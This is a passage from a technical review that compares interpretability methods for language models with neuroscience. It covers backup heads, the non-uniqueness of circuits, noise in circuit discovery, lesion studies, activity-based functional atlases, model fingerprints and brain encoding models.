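Finding language-selective units in 18 models supports a claim about those models, but we can't use it to predict where the units will be in another one. AlKhamissi and colleagues had to run the localizer separately on each model, much as Lipkin and colleagues did with each person.

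A neuron's depth in the network reveals a little about which domain it matters for. In the models that Han and colleagues studied, the important neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the middle and late layers, and only language also had a substantial share in early ones. Depth doesn't separate physical from social reasoning, because their neurons are in the same layers, whereas the corresponding networks in the brain occupy different areas of cortex.

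The location can also depend on the localizer. In the Qwen models that Tsvilodub and colleagues plotted, a theory-of-mind localizer based on false-belief stories selected units in the middle to late layers, while one based on irony and deceit selected units mostly in the last layers.

The pattern of sharing does recur across models. For each model, Han and colleagues ranked pairs of tasks by how many neurons they have in common, then compared the rankings. The average agreement was 0.70 on Kendall's $\tau$, so two models order about 85 per cent of comparisons the same way on average, ignoring ties. If arithmetic shares more neurons with code than with physics in one model, it probably does in another. This measure doesn't depend on how the neurons are numbered, so it is evidence for matching functional organisation but not for matching positions.

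These six models differ in size and mostly in family, so their agreement isn't specific to one design. But where they disagree, we can't tell whether the cause is the design, the data or the seed. The retrained copies of GPT-2 and Pythia would allow a direct test for language, but they are probably too small for the reasoning domains, since GPT-2 did no better than chance on those tasks.

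## Redundant circuits and the limits of lesion evidence

Premise 2 assumes that each network has a definite set of components for a task, and that we can compare these sets between networks. Researchers usually look for a network's set by ablation, which can mislead them when the network has more than one way to produce the answer.

### Backup heads and self-repair

When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name mover heads in GPT-2 small, they were surprised to find that the right name's lead over the wrong one fell by only about 5 per cent. Other heads had changed their output and made up for most of the loss. The researchers identified eight of these backup heads, which contribute much less to the answer when the name movers are working.

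Thomas McGrath and colleagues named this kind of compensation the Hydra effect in 2023. They found it even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. So dropout, which Wang and colleagues had suggested as a possible cause, can't be the only one.

A toy example shows why this is a problem for ablation. Suppose head A adds 3 points to the lead of "Mary" over "John". Head B, in a later layer, adds nothing if A's output is present and 3 points if it is missing.

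| Intervention | A adds | B adds | Lead of "Mary" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Remove A | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Remove B | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove A and hold B at its normal output | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing one head at a time would suggest that neither matters. Removing both shows that the model needs at least one of them, but not which one it normally uses. The last intervention does show this, because only A's output differs from its value in the intact model. Wang and colleagues used path patching, which relies on a similar idea, to identify name movers that the model can largely do without.

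Redundant heads can also be active at the same time. If A and B each always add 3 points to the correct answer's lead, removing either one halves the lead but leaves every answer correct. An experimenter who records only accuracy would miss the effect.

Some self-repair happens without a backup head. Removing a head's output can shorten the residual stream vector. The normalisation step then divides by a smaller length, which makes all the remaining contributions larger.

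Backup heads show degeneracy within a single network, whereas the lobster circuits with different synapses show it between individual animals. Self-repair also differs from a child's recovery after a stroke, because the backup heads respond within a single pass through the layers, without any learning or change to the network's weights.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the standard criteria of mechanistic interpretability identify only one explanation. They used networks small enough to check almost every candidate explanation. Their first example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1.

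To find circuits, researchers first tested every possible sub-network on its own, and 85 computed XOR without error. They then tried to interpret each of these circuits by assigning a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to each neuron.

Even a single neuron can be interpreted as two different logic gates. Suppose its activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if we count activations above 0.3 as "on", but an AND gate if we raise the cut-off to 0.7. Méloux and colleagues accepted an interpretation of a circuit if its gates matched the neurons' activations throughout the circuit. They found 45,543 acceptable interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

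They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that implement it. They tried two algorithms for XOR:

- Check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1.
- Check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

An algorithm passed if changing one of its intermediate values always had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding neurons. Both passed, with 159 perfect matches in total.

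The problem got worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. The number of explanations fell when one network had to learn several logic gates at once, although the decrease was no longer significant beyond four gates. Language models learn a huge number of tasks, so they may allow fewer alternative explanations than these networks.

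The counts also exaggerate how different the explanations are, because a circuit and the same circuit with one unnecessary connection can count as two. But not all the differences are this trivial, since two algorithms with different intermediate steps passed the same strict test in the same network.

Méloux and colleagues point out that a unique explanation may not be necessary to predict or control a model. Comparing the anatomy of two networks is more demanding, because if one network supports 85 circuits, researchers could report one of them for that network and another for its retrained copy even when the copy still contains all 85.

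### Different circuits for the same copying task

Nobody can test every sub-network of a language model, so researchers use algorithms that search for one good circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) examined how much the circuit found depends on the examples used in the search. In their task, the model reads five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the same five words again. It then has to predict the target word. The rule is always the same, but the words can be common or rare.

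The study used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each model, it used three samples of words from each of four frequency bands and three from a mixture of all four, with one circuit per sample, for a total of 75 circuits. The search algorithm removes a connection if replacing its value with the one from a corrupted prompt barely changes the model's output.

Word frequency accounted for little of the difference between the circuits for common and rare words. In the largest model, two circuits from different frequency bands shared 37 per cent of the connections that appeared in either, while two from the same band shared 39 per cent.

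The circuits nevertheless worked about equally well. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 per cent of connections recurred in all three circuits from the same band, but a circuit was about as accurate on the examples used to find another circuit as on its own. On examples from other bands, average accuracy fell only from 0.88 to 0.86. But the circuits weren't always interchangeable. Those found with rarer words scored 92 per cent on more common ones, while those found with more common words scored only 72 per cent on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being somewhat larger.

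Their test can detect real differences. They trained ten small transformers, identical except for the random seed, to follow one of two rules depending on the first token. One rule was to copy a word from the prompt and the other to answer from a memorised table. In six of the ten, ablation confirmed that the two rules depended on different components. In those six, the circuits for the two rules overlapped by 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on the same rule, and neither circuit worked well on the other rule.

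The seeds in this experiment also differed in a way that doesn't depend on circuit discovery. Three of the ten transformers failed to learn both rules, and a fourth learned them but failed the ablation test for separate components.

Each Pythia model seems to have one core mechanism for this task, although the connections the search algorithm selects around it vary. When Makou and colleagues disabled the connections in each of the 75 circuits and kept all the others, accuracy fell to zero for 69 circuits and to at most 0.44 per cent for the other six. A second, independent route to the answer should have survived. In all but the smallest model, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuit's accuracy.

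### Components that every task needs

A circuit can be stable and important without being specific to its task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Michael Li and Nishant Subramani tested this on six tasks, including addition, IOI and school science questions. The first version, from May 2026, covered seven models, while the revised version covers five, each with 2 to 4 billion parameters.

For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they selected the 10 per cent of attention heads and MLP blocks with the largest estimated effect on the answer. They defined the task's circuit as the components selected for at least half of the examples. They then did the same with single MLP neurons.

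| Unit | Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | Extra accuracy lost from removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of heads and blocks were consistent but not specific. Removing the addition circuit, for example, hurt other tasks about as much as removing those tasks' own circuits did. Circuits made of neurons were specific but not consistent, and on one model, circuits made of sparse autoencoder features behaved much like them.

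The larger units have low specificity partly because there are so few MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks, so 10 per cent is about 23 components. In the Gemma models, MLP blocks made up more than 93 per cent of a task's circuit. If nearly all of the 23 components are blocks, the circuit includes most of the model's blocks, and any two tasks' circuits must overlap heavily. Switching off that many blocks is a very crude lesion. The specificity of the neuron circuits agrees with the double dissociation Han and colleagues found with MLP neurons.

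The gap for heads and blocks was still small with a second discovery method, at 5.4 points instead of 0.7. But changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while the first method's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

### Discovery noise and differences between networks

Two published circuits can differ because the networks differ or because the discovery procedure gave different results. The second kind of variation is large even when the network stays the same:

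| What changed | Study | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| The sample of examples | Makou and colleagues | 0.39 to 0.80, depending on the model |
| The frequency of the words | Makou and colleagues | 0.37 to 0.76, depending on the model |
| The discovery method | Li and Subramani | 0.23 |
| The task | Li and Subramani | 0.56 |

Makou and colleagues compared connections, while Li and Subramani compared heads and blocks, so their figures aren't comparable. But both studies show that low overlap between two seeds isn't enough to establish that the networks differ. Suppose we match the heads of two retrained models and find that their circuits overlap by 0.40. This is evidence of a difference if two searches on the same model overlap by 0.90, but not if those searches also overlap by 0.40.

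This problem affects some of the evidence for premise 2 more than the rest. Bali and colleagues compared attention patterns directly, and Gurnee and colleagues compared neuron activity, so neither result depends on a circuit search. He and colleagues tested every pair of heads in each retrained GPT-2 small, so the different head numbers they found can't come from a search that stopped at one of several good answers. Tigges and colleagues ran a discovery method on each snapshot of Pythia, so some of the change they found in circuits during training could be noise from that method. Their finding that particular heads gained or lost a role is more secure, because they tested those heads individually.

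Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, developed a way to reduce the noise. It can be added to any discovery method:

1. Delete each example from the dataset at random with probability $p$.
2. Run the discovery method on the examples that remain.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component is selected.
4. Keep a component only if the counts show with high confidence that its selection rate is above a threshold $\tau$, for example 95 per cent.

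They prove that the decision to keep a component won't change if someone adds, removes or replaces up to $r$ examples, where

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor.$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, the fraction is 1.17, so the guarantee covers one changed example. With $p = 0.99$, it covers 59. However, the language datasets had only 100 examples each, so a run with $p = 0.99$ keeps one example on average, and if examples are deleted independently, more than a third of the runs would keep none. This is a reason for some caution about the largest guarantees.

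The resulting circuits were smaller and no less accurate. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the certified circuit needed 13 per cent of the model's connections to answer every test sentence correctly, compared with 30 per cent for the ordinary method. Anani and colleagues also repeated the procedure with 40 random seeds on an image network, and the circuits had an average overlap of 0.973. The seeds only determined which examples to delete, and the network was the same each time. The result therefore shows that the procedure is repeatable, but doesn't show whether retrained networks have the same circuits.

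Even with certification, two discovery methods could each give a stable circuit and still disagree with each other. Redundancy could also leave a certified circuit without a step that the network needs. If a search selects head A in half of the runs and an interchangeable head B in the other half, neither reaches the threshold, so the circuit omits both. The high accuracy of the certified circuits suggests that this wasn't a serious problem in the tasks tested.

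Stable circuits would make comparisons between seeds more informative, because less of the difference could come from the choice of examples. But a difference in structure still wouldn't show that the mechanisms differ. Researchers would also have to test whether each network works with the counterpart of the other's circuit, much as Makou and colleagues tested each circuit on the other frequency bands.

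### Lesions in a microprocessor

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording gave the classic warning about lesion studies in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and game consoles. Engineers know exactly how this chip works, so Jonas and Kording could check whether the methods gave correct results.

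The chip ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording disabled each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether each game still started. Disabling 1,565 of them had no effect, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any of the rest affected only one or two games. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, and have no special connection to any game, so it would be a mistake to call one whose loss stops only Donkey Kong a "Donkey Kong transistor".

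One reply is that a chip is too different from a brain. Engineers designed it, a transistor is far simpler than a neuron, and most chips have little of the redundancy found in nervous systems. Jonas and Kording acknowledged such differences, but argued that they don't excuse the methods' failure on a system that should be easier to understand.

Another reply is that the experiment was a poor version of neuroscience. Starting a video game involves a huge number of operations, and a good experimenter would choose simpler tasks, disable larger functional units and test specific hypotheses. This criticism is fair, but it implies that a list of lesions and deficits isn't enough to show what the parts do.

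In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Kayson Fakhar and Claus Hilgetag (2022) lesioned elements of a small network that plays an arcade game, both one at a time and in combinations. Single lesions gave a biased estimate of each element's contribution, and combined lesions revealed contributions that single lesions had not shown.

The lesson from the microprocessor also applies to language models. Li and Subramani found 17 components that belonged to the circuits for all six tasks in one Llama model. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the start of the text. If Li and Subramani had tested only addition, these components could have looked like an addition circuit.

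### Experiments that brains don't allow

Many of the practical obstacles to lesion studies in brains don't exist in neural networks. A stroke rarely damages just one area, no two patients have the same injury, and the brain may reorganise before anyone tests it. Neuroscientists can temporarily silence chosen cells in animals, but the animal may be tired or have learned something by the next trial.

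After ablating part of a network, researchers can restore the original weights and run the same text again, with at most tiny rounding differences. They can also record every activation and see which heads change their output when another head is removed. They can then hold those heads at their normal output, as in the last row of the toy example, to separate what the removed head contributes from how the rest of the network responds.

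Experimenters have to choose what to put in place of the activity they remove. When Makou and colleagues set all connections outside their circuits to zero, instead of to values from corrupted prompts, accuracy fell to near chance in the three largest models. An intact circuit can therefore look broken because of how the experimenter disabled everything around it.

Researchers can ablate any combination of components, but they can't test every combination. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of attention heads and 487,344 groups of three, few enough to test when the model is this small and the task is short, but it has about $2 \times 10^{43}$ possible sets of heads in total. To save time, researchers often test combinations of only those heads that have a large effect individually. This can miss backup heads, which may have almost no effect until the heads they replace are removed.

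## Functional atlases built by clustering network activity

Researchers who use a localizer or an ablation start with a task and look for the components it depends on. To make an atlas, they record activity across a whole network, group the parts that behave alike, and only then ask what each group does. A clustering method will divide any data into groups, so getting parcels out of it proves little. Glasser's map of the human cortex is convincing because several kinds of measurement changed at the same borders and most of the areas turned up again in new people. A parcellation of a language model should pass similar tests:

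- Reproducibility: new text should produce much the same parcels.
- Agreement between independent measures: borders drawn from activity should match borders drawn from something else, such as the weights.
- Causal relevance: changing a parcel's activity should change the behaviour it supposedly supports, and do so more than changing another parcel.
- Recurrence: another individual, such as a copy trained from a different seed, should have corresponding parcels.

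### From sentences to parcels

*NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* describes an unusually elaborate atlas. The main version covers Gemma2-2B, and the researchers made two more, for the instruction-tuned Gemma2-9B-IT and for Llama-3.1-8B. They proceeded in six steps:

1. Collect text. From 5,683 papers about language models, they compiled a list of 45 capabilities, such as causal reasoning and information retrieval, along with the datasets that the papers use to test them.
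2. Record features. They ran questions and answers through the model and used existing sparse autoencoders to turn the residual stream into features. They averaged each feature over each sentence of the answer. For Gemma2-2B, 26 layers with 16,384 features each give 425,984 features.
3. Screen the features, keeping those that are active often enough but not everywhere.
4. Compress each remaining feature's list of activations into a shorter profile that keeps at least 80 per cent of the variance.
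5. Cluster the features into parcels.
6. Name the parcels. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, read keywords and 50 sentences that strongly activated a parcel, then wrote a name and a description.

The screening in step 3 uses a selectivity index. If $x$ lists a feature's activation in every sentence, then

$$G(x) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{mean}(|x|)^2}{\mathrm{mean}(x^2)}.$$

A feature with the same activation in every sentence scores 0 for selectivity. One with the same activation in a tenth of the sentences and inactive in the rest scores 0.9. In Gemma2-2B, the researchers kept only features that were in the more selective half and active in more than 3 per cent of sentences. A feature for one rare disease would probably be excluded, so the atlas divides up the model's fairly common features, not the whole network. For Gemma2-9B-IT, the dictionaries also cover only three of the 42 layers.

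In step 5, each feature $j$ joins the parcel $p$ with the lowest cost:

$$J(j,p) = 1 - \cos(z_j,\mu_p) + 0.01\sum_\ell r_{p,\ell}\,|\ell-\ell_j|.$$

Here $z_j$ is the feature's profile and $\mu_p$ is the parcel's average profile. The sum is the average distance, in layers, from the feature's layer $\ell_j$ to the layers of the parcel's current members, where $r_{p,\ell}$ is the share of members in layer $\ell$.

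A feature in layer 10 could join either of two parcels. The first parcel's members are all in layer 12, and its cosine with the feature is 0.60, so the cost is 0.40 + 0.02 = 0.42. The second parcel has half its members in layer 2 and half in layer 6, an average of six layers from the feature. Its cosine with the feature is 0.63, so the cost is 0.37 + 0.06 = 0.43. The feature joins the first parcel, although it responds a little more like the second.

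In the clustering, ten layers of distance count as much as a drop of 0.1 in similarity, so parcels can still be spread across layers. One called "Contradiction Analysis" has features in layers 4 to 7, 11, 13 and 15. The researchers stress that their parcels are sets of features and not places, unlike the parcels of a cortical map, which divide continuous tissue.

We shouldn't infer much from the layers a parcel occupies, because the cost function favours neighbouring layers and so builds in some grouping by depth. The residual stream also carries information forward, so the dictionaries of successive layers can contain near-copies of one feature. A parcel that covers layers 4 to 7 may partly consist of one feature counted four times.

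### Why 270 parcels

The researchers tried every multiple of ten from 10 to 300 parcels and scored each number $k$ by

$$C(k) = 0.4\,\widetilde{\mathrm{Gap}}(k) + 0.3\,\widetilde{Q}(k) + 0.3\,[1-\widetilde{R}(k)].$$

The gap statistic measures how much tighter the clusters are than clusters in data without structure. $Q$ is the quality of the parcels' descriptions, and $R$ is how often two descriptions cover the same function. The tildes mark measures rescaled so that the lowest of the 30 candidates is 0 and the highest is 1.

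GPT-OSS-20B rated the descriptions and confirmed which ones were redundant, so 60 per cent of the score depends at least partly on a language model's judgement. The researchers acknowledge this and say they used these ratings only to choose the number of parcels, not to validate the atlas. The score peaked at 270 parcels for both Gemma models and at 240 for Llama. Since 270 is close to the largest number they tried for Gemma2-2B, a finer division might have scored higher. Using 270 parcels gives a convenient level of detail, but we have little reason to think the model contains 270 natural areas.

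### Stability, prediction and steering

To test stability, the researchers rebuilt the Gemma2-2B atlas with 16 combinations of settings and compared every pair of versions. They matched each parcel with the most similar one in the other version and scored the match by intersection over union. The average score over all 120 pairs was 0.786.

That average includes 24 pairs that differ only in how long the clustering ran and were practically identical, and 16 pairs that compare two settings with almost the same result. The remaining 80 pairs average about 0.68. This is far above chance, but a moderate change in how much the researchers compressed the data still moved a fair number of features to other parcels. The test also used the same text throughout, so it doesn't show that new sentences would give the same parcels.

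A different test did use new text, taken from 40 datasets that the researchers had held back. GPT-OSS-20B received each sentence with the descriptions of the ten parcels that best fitted it, and predicted how active the parcels would be. Its predictions correlated with actual activity at 0.27 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.21 in Gemma2-9B-IT, compared with 0.17 and 0.15 for the best alternative methods. The descriptions therefore contain information about when a parcel is active, but a correlation of 0.27 accounts for only about 7 per cent of the variation. Some of the error may come from GPT-OSS-20B rather than the parcels.

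The causal evidence is better, though the controls could be stronger. The researchers suppressed the parcel most closely linked to a capability and measured the probability the model still gave to the correct answers on datasets for that capability. In Llama-3.1-8B, the typical probability per answer token fell to about a third of its normal value, compared with 84 per cent after suppressing unrelated parcels. In Gemma2-9B-IT, it fell to 90 per cent, compared with 97 per cent for unrelated parcels. The researchers had linked parcels to capabilities partly because steering them changed the answers, so some difference between linked and unrelated parcels was to be expected.

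They also amplified single parcels to see whether the model's text moved towards the parcel's description. They left out examples where the text didn't change and, when they tried several strengths, counted only the best result for each example, both of which make success look more common than it was.

Steering had its largest effect on refusals of harmful requests. Gemma2-2B originally refused 38.3 per cent of the requests in AdvBench, a standard test set. It refused 98.6 per cent after the researchers amplified up to three parcels that were more active during refusals and suppressed up to three that were more active during compliance. In Llama, the same procedure raised refusals only from 72.4 to 79.8 per cent. These figures compare the steered model with the unsteered one, so they show that the parcels can control refusal but don't rule out that other groups of features could too.

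### Units that rise and fall together

An atlas can be built without a dictionary of features. *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) applies independent component analysis (ICA), a method that neuroscientists use to find networks in fMRI scans. ICA assumes that the recorded signals are weighted sums of hidden sources that vary independently. If one unit's activity is $2a + b$ and another's is $a + 3b$, ICA estimates $a$ and $b$. It also estimates how strongly each source contributes to each unit's activity. The units above a threshold for a given source make up a functional network.

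Liu and colleagues recorded the outputs of the MLP blocks in three models while the models processed news, encyclopedia articles, mathematics and code. They analysed 100 texts of each kind together to derive ten template networks. Then they derived separate networks from each of 100 further texts and counted how many overlapped with a template by more than 0.2. This is a lenient standard, since two networks of 60 units each reach 0.2 if they share 20 units. The researchers chose it because networks with that much overlap look similar to the eye.

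| Model | Matches with a template, all texts |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2,716 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 648 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 19 |

The networks clearly recur in GPT-2, but they almost vanish in ChatGLM3, the largest of the three models. Liu and colleagues suspect that larger models divide their functions more finely, so that ten networks per text are too few to capture them. That's plausible and easy to test with longer texts and more networks. Until someone runs that test, the ChatGLM3 result is evidence against stable networks at this level of detail, or at least against this way of finding them.

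They also found that masking certain key networks, which typically contain less than 2 per cent of the units, severely damaged performance, and that keeping less than a tenth of the units was enough to match the original. Outliers, units with very large activations, could explain part of this, as they could for the language units that AlKhamissi and colleagues removed. An ICA map keeps the scale of the original signals unless one standardises them first, so outliers are more likely to pass the threshold.

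Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, used the correlations directly instead of reducing them to networks. For each text, they computed how strongly the activity of every pair of units in one layer correlates across tokens. This gave them a graph with units as nodes and correlations as connections. They then trained a simple predictor to estimate from the graph how well the model predicts that text.

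The graphs explained 91 per cent of the variation in GPT-2's performance, while predictors that used the activations explained about 40 per cent. There were about 10,000 texts per model, with a fifth kept for testing. Results were similar in models from two other families. With only the strongest 1 per cent of connections, the graphs still explained more than 60 per cent of the variation.

The comparison favours the graphs, because a layer with 768 units has nearly 300,000 distinct pairs and the predictor can use all of them. Still, the result shows that the pattern of co-activity varies with how well a model handles a text. The graphs fall well short of an atlas. They have no borders until someone divides them into groups, and the predictor works only for the model it was trained on, because its inputs are particular numbered units. Zheng and colleagues also report a stable "default network"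 and highly connected hub units in Qwen2.5 models, and they intervened on the top 1 per cent of units to show that the models use this structure.

### Fingerprints of a lineage

If networks of co-active units are characteristic of a model, they might reveal where the model came from. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *FNF*, developed the Functional Network Fingerprint to detect companies that present a modified copy of someone else's model as their own. The method works as follows:

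1. Run ten texts through both models.
2. Use ICA to extract 64 functional networks from each model, based on the output of one of its blocks.
3. For each network, average the activity of its units at every token.
4. Correlate every network in one model with every network in the other, using ranks instead of raw values, and average over the texts.
5. Report the highest of the 64 × 64 = 4,096 correlations.

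| Models compared | What they share | Score |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B and its chat version | Inherited weights | 0.95 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat and Llemma-7B, a relative trained on 700 billion more tokens | Inherited weights | 0.83 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat and Vicuna-v1.5, a relative with light further training | Inherited weights | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B | Model series | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B | Model series | 0.46 |
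| LLaMA2-7B-chat and Amber | Architecture | 0.30 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat and OpenLLaMA-7B | Architecture | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA3-8B | No common lineage | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and ChatGLM3-6B | No common lineage | 0.17 |

Reordering a model's parameters left its score against the original above 0.99, because the method groups units by what they do, not by their index. Removing half of a model's parameters left scores at 0.5 or higher.

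Centred kernel alignment, the measure that Bali and colleagues used on the residual stream, separated lineages less well than the fingerprint did. It gave 0.91 for ChatGLM2-6B and LLaMA3-8B, which are unrelated, while the fingerprint gave only 0.32. Quite different networks can evidently score high on centred kernel alignment.

The fingerprint is good evidence that related models share at least one network. The score is the single best match among 4,096, so it isn't evidence that their whole sets of networks correspond. Different model families also usually split text into different tokens, and that alone might lower their scores under a method that compares activity token by token.

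Liu and colleagues conclude that separate model series are better seen as different "neural species" than as individuals of one species, each with its own history of architecture, tokenizer, training data and optimisation. They contrast this with people, who show similar activity on the same task because they share an anatomy that evolution shaped.

A map of the human brain can be valid even though it doesn't fit an octopus. Similarly, if Gemma and Llama are like different species, a parcel found in one and missing in the other is little evidence about whether atlases work. The appropriate test is whether the parcel recurs in models trained with the same recipe from different seeds, which are the closest counterparts to individuals of the same species.

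The table compares models that are either more closely or more distantly related than in that case. A fine-tuned or pruned copy is more like the same animal after further experience or surgery than a second member of its species, while models from other families are like other species. The Qwen2.5 models of different sizes come closest to the missing case. They can't be simple copies of each other, since their layers have different widths, yet they match better than the two LLaMA2 lookalikes that other teams trained on other data. The lead is small for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which scores 0.46 with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.38 for the unrelated LLaMA3-8B. If common data and training methods account for the better match, two models trained from different seeds should match at least as well, because they also have the same size.

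"Species" is a loose term here because separately trained series share no ancestral weights. Any parcel they have in common would have arisen through convergence.

### Four tests, four methods

| Method | New text | Independent measures | Causal relevance | Other individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *NeuroCogMap* | Partly: descriptions predict activity weakly | Not established | Yes, with imperfect controls | Partial match across two families |
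| Liu and colleagues, ICA networks | Yes in GPT-2, hardly in ChatGLM3 | Activity only | Yes, by masking | Each model has its own networks |
| Zheng and colleagues | Yes, for predicting performance | Activity only | Yes, for hub units | Each model has its own graph |
| Liu and colleagues, fingerprint | Same ten texts throughout | Activity only | Not its purpose | Modified copies match, other families don't |

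Causal relevance is the easiest test to apply to a neural network, since researchers can change any activation. Testing whether independent measures agree should also be feasible. NeuroCogMap already estimates connections between parcels from the autoencoders' weights, by measuring the alignment between the direction that an earlier layer's feature writes and the direction that a later layer's feature reads. But it draws the parcels first and adds the connections afterwards. Researchers could instead cluster the features by these connections alone and see whether the same parcels emerge. That would be closer to what anatomists do when they require tissue and function to change at the same border.

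### Matching parcels between two seeds

Recurrence is harder to test, even when retrained models are available. Intersection over union can only compare parcellations of the same units. It works for 16 versions of one Gemma atlas, but not for models trained from different seeds, which have no common set of units. Even two dictionaries trained on the same model share only some of their features.

What researchers can compare is how parcels respond to the same stimuli. Suppose seeds A and B each have three parcels, and both models read a sum, a piece of code, a joke and a news item. These are the parcels' average activations:

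| Parcel | Sum | Code | Joke | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| A2 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| A3 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| B1 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 6 |
| B2 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| B3 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The correlations between the rows are:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | −0.76 | **0.95** | 0.43 |
| A2 | **0.95** | −0.80 | −0.43 |
| A3 | −0.57 | 0.07 | **0.43** |

Matching the parcels by number would pair A1 with B1, which respond in nearly opposite ways. The one-to-one pairing with the highest total is A1 with B2, A2 with B1, and A3 with B3. The first two pairs look convincing, but A3 and B3 may be paired only because they were left over. A3 responds strongly to code and moderately to news, while B3 responds to everything, with only a mild preference for code. The procedure assigns A3 a partner even if B contains no real counterpart.

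With only four stimuli, even a correlation of 0.95 is weaker evidence than it seems. If two parcels' responses to four stimuli are independent draws from a normal distribution, every correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely. The best match among three unrelated parcels would reach 0.43 almost two-thirds of the time. In an atlas with 270 parcels, at least one unrelated parcel would reach 0.95 more than 99 per cent of the time. With 1,000 independent stimuli, the best match among 270 unrelated parcels would typically reach only about 0.09. But sentences from the same dataset resemble each other, so 1,000 sentences provide less information than 1,000 independent stimuli.

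NeuroCogMap matched parcels across its three models by description instead. For each parcel, it picked the five most similar descriptions in the other model, and GPT-OSS-20B judged which described the closest function. It then fitted a simple regression between the two parcels' activity on some sentences and tested it on others. The regression worked better for matched parcels than for random pairs. Testing on separate sentences is a strength because a chance match is unlikely to survive it. But random pairs are an easy standard to beat. Two parcels that both respond to mathematics would beat it even if one is involved in reading numbers and the other in checking results.

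Llama's atlas also has fewer parcels than Gemma2-2B's (240 versus 270), so a one-to-one pairing leaves at least 30 Gemma parcels unmatched. Some of these may be halves of a parcel that the clustering left whole in Llama. Atlases from two seeds could differ in the same way, and a one-to-one pairing would then count finer clustering as a difference in function.

A fair test would therefore need two reference scores. Researchers could build an atlas for each of several retrained Pythia models, pair the parcels across models using half of the stimuli, and measure the correlations on the other half. Comparing two atlases of a single model, made with separately trained dictionaries, would give the highest score to expect. Comparing with an atlas of a model from another family would show how much agreement comes simply from reading the same text. If the retrained models scored close to the same-model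 level, a parcel's description would also apply to the next training run, even though its features would not. Each training run would need its own atlas if the scores were closer to the other-family level.

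## Direct comparisons between language models and brains

Researchers can match parcels in two networks by their responses to the same text, and they can match a network to a person in a brain scanner in much the same way. They often take a good match as a sign that the model and the brain compute something in common. Whether a good match also shows that parts of the two play the same role depends on what the match measures.

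### Encoding models

The usual tool is an encoding model, a regression that predicts brain responses from a model's activations. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, used fMRI scans of eight people who heard 27 stories. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the text of the stories through a language model and record its activations at every word.
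2. Allow for the delay in the brain's blood response and average the activations over each two-second scan.
3. For each voxel, use about three quarters of the stories to fit weights that predict its response from the activations.
4. Predict the responses to the remaining stories and correlate these predictions with the recordings.

Step 3 uses ridge regression, which chooses weights $w$ and a constant $b$ to minimise

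$$\sum_t (y_t - w\cdot f_t - b)^2 + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

where $y_t$ is the voxel's response in scan $t$ and $f_t$ lists the model's activations. The last term keeps the weights small. Without it, thousands of activations could fit the noise in the training stories and then predict new stories badly.

Even a perfect model couldn't reach a correlation of 1, because the recordings contain noise. The highest score it could expect is called the noise ceiling. Researchers can estimate this ceiling by playing the same story twice. If a voxel's two responses correlate at $\rho$ and the noise is independent each time, a perfect prediction would correlate with a single recording at about $\sqrt{\rho}$. A voxel with $\rho = 0.25$ therefore has a ceiling of 0.5, and a score of 0.3 would be 60 per cent of that ceiling.

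The best layers of GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, reached a raw correlation of about 0.31 in Guo and colleagues' data. This corresponds to about 10 per cent of the variation in the recordings. We can't tell from this correlation how much of the other 90 per cent is noise.

### Shared information without a shared mechanism

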